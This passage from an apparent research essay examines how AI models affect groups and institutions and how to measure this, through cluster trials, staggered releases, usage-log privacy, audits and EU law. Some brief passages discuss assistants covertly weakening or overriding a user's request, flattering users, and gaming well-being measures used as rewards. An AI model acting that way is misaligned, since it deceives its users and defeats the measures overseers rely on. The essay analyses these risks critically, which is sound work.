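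Evaluating institutions requires much less agreement about values than thick models of value might suggest. A researcher does not need a theory of flourishing to find out whether a company chooses between AI models by user engagement, or whether people without AI agents wait longer at a clinic. The research needs only a reasonable suspicion of harm and a way to detect it at an acceptable cost. The public can then argue about what to do.

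Developers would be justified in reshaping institutions only if they knew which changes were improvements, had the consent of the people affected, and were better placed to act than legislatures, courts or professions. A developer is also one of the institutions to be aligned, and would have a conflict of interest in redesigning the market or regulator that constrains it. Edelman and colleagues call for researchers, policymakers and the public to work together, and don't propose leaving the job to AI companies, but they say little about who would make the final decisions.

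Developers change institutions whenever they release a widely used product, so they can't claim to leave institutions alone. It seems fair to expect developers to limit the damage, for example by making their agents identify themselves so that a clinic can cap their requests. That is very different from letting developers decide how clinics should work.

### Objections and replies

Großmann warns that "misalignment" could become a name for anything that goes wrong. If an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, its users would have been delighted, and it would be strange to call the system misaligned because of what other people did with the design decades later. A critic could add that deciding which social outcomes are good is simply politics.

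Evaluators can answer the first point by stating in advance whose values they are using, which outcome they will look at and over what period, so that a product can pass as well as fail. The critic is right on the second point, but a company already makes a political decision when it picks its raters or measures engagement, and the public has less chance to object. The warning about the word is still a good one, because if a product halves the number of people who share what they know, saying so is more informative than calling the product misaligned.

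A more serious worry is that whoever defines collective values could abuse that power. Moral Graph Elicitation offers some protection, because anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who proposed it. But the organisers choose the questions, the model that writes the stories and the method of picking winners, and in the example about the mentor, the choice of method changed which value won. Even a "grammar" of values can exclude people. Someone who says "abolish the police" will face questions about the personal value behind this political demand, though the demand itself may be what they wanted to express.

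Defenders can reply that a few raters and employees already set the defaults for everyone. That supports spreading the power out more than it supports handing it to a different small group. Separate bodies, rights of appeal and freedom to use another assistant would help, but they would also slow decisions down, and slow correction is one of the faults that Edelman and colleagues want to fix.

Some people will fear that assistants would betray their users for the common good. Secretly weakening a user's letter to protect the street would be as objectionable as doing so to protect her from herself. But good institutions can make such interference unnecessary. A lawyer can argue wholeheartedly for one side because the court also has an opposing lawyer, a judge and rules of evidence. Likewise, if the clinic allows each patient one extra request, an agent can do its best for its patient within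 that limit.

There is no judge on the street, so the assistant's own conduct matters more there. It can mention to its user what the neighbour might say, and tell her if it won't write something. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that assistants will sometimes find a deeper value behind a request and answer in a way that reframes the situation. That is good advice if she agrees with the new framing, but the assistant overrules her if it acts on that framing without asking.

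The last objection is that hardly any of this exists. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models of value as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Institutional design has a longer record outside AI, but their paper uses two of its best-known products, kidney exchanges and school-choice systems, as examples of the preference-based approach. Rankings may work well when the question is narrow and people know their options. Thick models would have to prove useful for vaguer questions, such as what kind of street people want to live on.

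Within AI, monitoring and fines curbed collusion between the two simulated firms. But everyone already agreed that collusion was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to discover a collective value first. The Moral Graph Elicitation trial did produce values that most participants considered fair, but it didn't test whether a company would keep following them once doing so cost it money.

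## How effects on groups and institutions could be measured

Before a release, developers mostly test single answers. Such a test can show whether a letter to a neighbour about a noisy saw is accurate and polite, but not whether the neighbours are still on speaking terms a month later. Gabriel and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap" between tests of models and effects on society. Testing whole conversations helps only partly, because some problems show only across several conversations. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. Ten signs in one conversation may reflect curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks suggests a more serious problem.

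### When one person's treatment changes another's result

Researchers usually establish cause and effect by giving a treatment to some randomly chosen people and comparing them with the rest. The comparison assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's result. When it does, statisticians call this *interference*.

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. A writing assistant makes its user about twice as likely to be hired as someone without one:

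| Applicants with the assistant | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 10% | – |

A trial that gave the assistant to a random half of applicants would show that it doubles a person's chance of getting a job. That result is correct, and it would help an applicant decide whether to use the assistant. But half the gap between the groups comes from losses among the applicants without it, and a government that paid for everyone to have the assistant would create no jobs.

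Something similar may have happened on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 it gave members on its higher-priced plans a tool that writes a cover letter in one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) estimates that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, though this result was not robust. It found no change in total hiring. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply weakened by 52%, even for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' past records, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started. A comparison of workers with and without the tool would miss that harm because it falls on both groups.

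Interference can also hide a benefit or make a harm look smaller. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, for two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person. Some participants said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

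The trial doesn't show how those friends were affected. They may have enjoyed being asked or found it a nuisance. It also doesn't show what would happen if a whole town gave up AI. People might gain more company because their friends would also be looking for help. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) distinguishes between a local intervention, in which one person quits while others carry on, and a global one, in which everyone quits. Felton adds that quitting after years of use may not undo the effects of having started.

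*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom received it. Regular use cut time spent on email by 3.6 hours a week but did not change time in meetings. The typical worker had only one close colleague with access, so the trial couldn't show how a firm would change if everybody used Copilot.

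### Randomising whole groups

One solution is to randomise schools, firms or towns instead of individuals. A particularly informative version randomises both places and individuals. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment with help for young job seekers in France. Each of 235 local labour markets was randomly assigned a share of job seekers who would be offered help, from none to all, and the individuals were then chosen at random. Job seekers who were not offered help in places where many others were could then be compared with job seekers in places where nobody was. Those offered help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but partly at the expense of the others, and the programme seemed to have very little net benefit.

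The same design would suit assistants. A company could vary the share of users in each town who get a less flattering version, then survey residents who don't use an assistant. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that non-users are also exposed to AI through their social contacts and the institutions they deal with.

Existing group trials of AI mostly concern education. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews several, including one with 839 high-school students in Turkey who were learning mathematics on an online platform. The researchers measured the results with an exam that the students took without AI. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises an experiment with 515 start-ups, which suggests that firms gain more when their teams learn where to reorganise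 work around AI than when they only have access to it. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare* describes a plan to give village doctors in a county in Guizhou, China, an AI health assistant.

The main cost of these designs is precision, because people in the same group tend to resemble one another. A trial with n people in groups of m has about as much information as one with this many independent people:

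n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. According to Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children’s mental health*, a British trial of limits on social media will involve about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 schools, and whole year groups will share the same conditions to capture effects among friends. If each school contributes three year groups, the trial will have 90 groups of about 44 pupils. With ρ at 0.05, it would be about as precise as a trial with 1,300 independent pupils. Born in Bradford's *The IRL Trial* gives an end date of April 2028, so there are no results yet.

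Chance differences between groups also matter more when there are few groups. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines a trial in 44 high-school mathematics classrooms, 13 of which used a basic chatbot. Six of those 13 had teachers who taught no classroom in any other part of the trial, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's.

Over a billion people already use AI, so no researcher could keep a comparison town free of it for a year. Trials of particular features, such as memory or automatic requests, are more realistic, but they would still miss effects that cross town boundaries, including most effects on national politics or a worldwide website.

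### Staggered releases

Companies often release a feature to some users before others. If they chose the order of towns or schools at random, researchers could compare those that had the feature with those still waiting, and everyone would get it in the end. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026) proposes this as a fallback for schools that can't accept a permanent comparison group. OpenAI offered enhanced personalisation to paying subscribers first, but that order is much less useful because subscribers differ from other users.

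Researchers can also study the effects of changes made by others, such as bans on AI-generated content. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compares 18 Stack Exchange communities that had imposed such bans by April 2023 with others that hadn't. But communities chose whether to impose a ban, and their members may have changed their behaviour before the ban began.

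Existing trends can be just as misleading. In Ibrahim and Zaki's study of Reddit, posts to communities for casual questions fell by 18.3% relative to other communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, so the fall is not strong evidence of an effect. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same analysis on earlier dates, an easy check that every study of this kind should include. When a change reaches a whole country at once, there may be no untreated group for comparison, and researchers have to rely on long records from before the change.

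### Following people for longer

Long-term studies can show whether people stand by what they did with an assistant's help. For example, researchers could ask people a day, a month and a year after sending a letter whether they would send it again, and whether they wish they had wanted something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires to track values and well-being alongside conversations.

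Dropout is a serious problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them about a year later. If, hypothetically, 30% of those 439 regretted their use, the share among all the original participants could be anywhere from 11% (if none of the missing people did) to 74% (if they all did). Paying people to answer a short final survey may improve the evidence more than asking the remaining participants longer questions.

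Repeated questions can also make people more reflective. Researchers can measure this effect by questioning some participants only at the end of the study. They should also report how many people got better and how many got worse, because an average can hide both. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible case in which an assistant helps one user think through a worry and encourages another to keep seeking reassurance.

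### Usage data and privacy

Usage logs record what people do when nobody has recruited them for a study. The Claude usage study, for instance, covered 1.5 million conversations. But logs can't establish what caused a change, and they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on logs to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

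Conversations with assistants can be very private. Mitchell and colleagues mention one protection, *local differential privacy*, which adds random errors to data before they leave a person's device. In a simple version, each phone tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether a conversation had a certain problem, and on tails it reports yes or no at random. If 10% of conversations have the problem, 30% of the reports will be "yes". An analyst can work back from 30% to 10% without knowing whether any particular "yes" is true.

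The coin method works well for common problems but badly for rare ones. The Claude study found severe distortion of reality in 0.076% of conversations. Estimating a rate that low with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 130 million reports. For rare harms, it may be more practical for a small team to read a sample under strict rules, though users would have to trust that team.

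### Checking simulations against events

Simulations can explore harms that would be unethical to cause, but their results may depend on unmeasured assumptions. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated pupils who consulted chatbots over 50 days. When the researchers removed the pupils' midday influence on one another, many results moved outside the range of the original runs.

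A simulation is more useful if its makers fit it to data from before a release, publish a prediction and then compare that prediction with what happens. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) comes fairly close for hiring. It estimates a model of the job market from Freelancer.com data, then simulates what would happen if writing an application took no effort. Cui and colleagues' measurements of the real market provide only a partial check, because just 17% of the letters in their data came from the site's writing tool, leaving the market far from the simulated one.

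The lock-in simulation predicts that people adapt sooner to a sudden change in circumstances if their assistants update memories faster. A company could test this by giving a faster memory system to randomly chosen towns first.

### Auditing how a company chooses

None of these studies would show why a company released one version of an assistant instead of another. An auditor would need a list of all the versions tested, the measures used for each, the objections staff raised and the reasons for the final choice. For OpenAI's flattering update, such a record would have shown that the company gave more weight to a favourable user trial than to expert testers' doubts.

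Suppose a company says it puts users' benefit ahead of engagement. Six times in a year, it chooses between a more engaging version of its assistant and one that users later say helped them more. If it released the more engaging version all six times, its statement would be hard to believe, because choosing by coin toss would produce that result only 1.6% of the time.

Large social networks and search engines already undergo yearly independent audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Outside researchers can also investigate specific effects. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the organisation AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data under the act to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. One weakness of the official audits is that the companies pay for them. An auditor may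 also find that a company followed its own procedure but not learn whether users were better off.

### What to measure

The harms discussed so far need different measures, and each measure can mislead:

| Harm | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that people don't repair | Whether both sides, asked a month later, consider the dispute settled fairly | Someone who has given up may call it settled |
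| Less variety of views | Differences within and between groups, along with the average view | Software that scores the views may have biases of its own |
| Less shared knowledge | New problems solved in public, and how many people solve them | AI-written answers can raise the count |
| Slow change in values | The same questions asked before a change in circumstances and at least twice after it | Faster change is not always better |
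| Congestion | Waiting times and requests per appointment, for people with and without agents | Demand may have risen for other reasons |

Studies of how assistants affect conflicts need to question both people involved, because the problem came from one person's satisfaction. Even with both sets of answers, the outcome can be hard to judge, since a lasting separation may be the right result.

To measure variety, an analysis described in *AI and jobs* (2025) placed 67.9 million research papers in a space according to their content. AI-assisted research covered an area about 5% narrower than other research. This width depends on the most unusual papers, so the rest could become more alike without changing it. The analysis also found that, for AI-assisted research, papers citing the same work cited each other 24% less often.

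Counting public contributions can hide changes in who makes them. After ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow users who had mainly asked questions posted more answers, while those who had mainly answered posted fewer, according to *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026). The new answers also became more like AI-generated ones, but a copied answer and an original solution would be counted the same in a total.

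The speed at which opinion changes is harder to measure than the change itself. Suppose support for flexible Sunday hours stands at 20% when a new factory brings shift work to a town, and at 40% six months later. Opinion may have settled, or it may be halfway to 60%. Researchers would need another survey to find out, so the table specifies at least two surveys after the change in circumstances.

### What European law requires

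The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to these duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

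OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, including harm to minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. It must also undergo independent audits, publish a record of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. These duties could cover emotional dependence and some effects on public opinion. Lost apologies and crowded clinics are not listed, so an assessor would have to argue that they fall under a listed risk.

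It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, the law could cover a user's search for noise regulations but not ChatGPT's help with the angry letter that follows. Other companies' chatbots would need their own designations, unless they are part of a service that is already designated.

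The EU's AI Act covers more assistants but regulates them differently. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost certainly exceed that. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

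The act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", but ties that risk to a model's most advanced capabilities. The accompanying code of practice singles out four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is the closest of these to the effects discussed here. But an assistant can agree with people too often without any advanced capability, and giving good private advice is not manipulation, even if a public website empties as a result. Together, the two laws therefore let regulators ask about some aggregate effects, but do not clearly require anyone to measure most of them.

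### Who should hold the data and act on it

Companies hold nearly all the long-term records of how people use assistants. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data relevant to systemic risks, and lets others use publicly accessible data. Access to public data is much less useful for studying assistants than for studying social networks, because hardly any conversations with assistants are public.

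Companies left to do this research themselves might withhold unflattering results. The Copilot study did report unflattering findings about meetings, even though Microsoft supplied the data and employed three of the four researchers, but another company might not have published them. Giving a government every conversation would be worse, because people tell assistants about their health, politics and marriages. A better arrangement would leave the records with the company and let independent researchers run approved analyses on them, taking away only totals. The company could check a report for confidential information but not block its conclusions. Freelancer.com accepted similar terms for the cover-letter study.

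Findings also need consequences. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act, but an investigation can take years. Agreeing on a limit before a staggered release would be quicker. For example, the release would pause if waiting times at clinics in the first towns rose by more than a tenth compared with the other towns. Some problems don't need a regulator, since a clinic that sees it is congested can cap requests that week.

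### When a measure becomes a target

Measures tend to become less informative once people are rewarded for improving them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, employers could learn something about an applicant from a tailored cover letter when writing one took effort, but much less once a tool could produce one in a click.

The same could happen to measures of social harm. If a regulator counted apologies, a developer could train its assistant to add one to every letter, and neighbours would learn to ignore them. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to use long-term measures as rewards in training, so that assistants are rewarded for more than a good first impression. That would probably be better than training for immediate approval, but a model could game these measures just as it could game a well-being score.

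Evaluators could therefore keep some measures out of training and change them from time to time. They could also prefer outcomes that are hard to fake, such as how long patients wait, over features of an answer. A drawback of secrecy is that a company facing a fine is entitled to know what it did wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the outcome that matters, such as whether both neighbours consider their dispute settled, but keep secret the exact questions and the list of towns where researchers will ask them.
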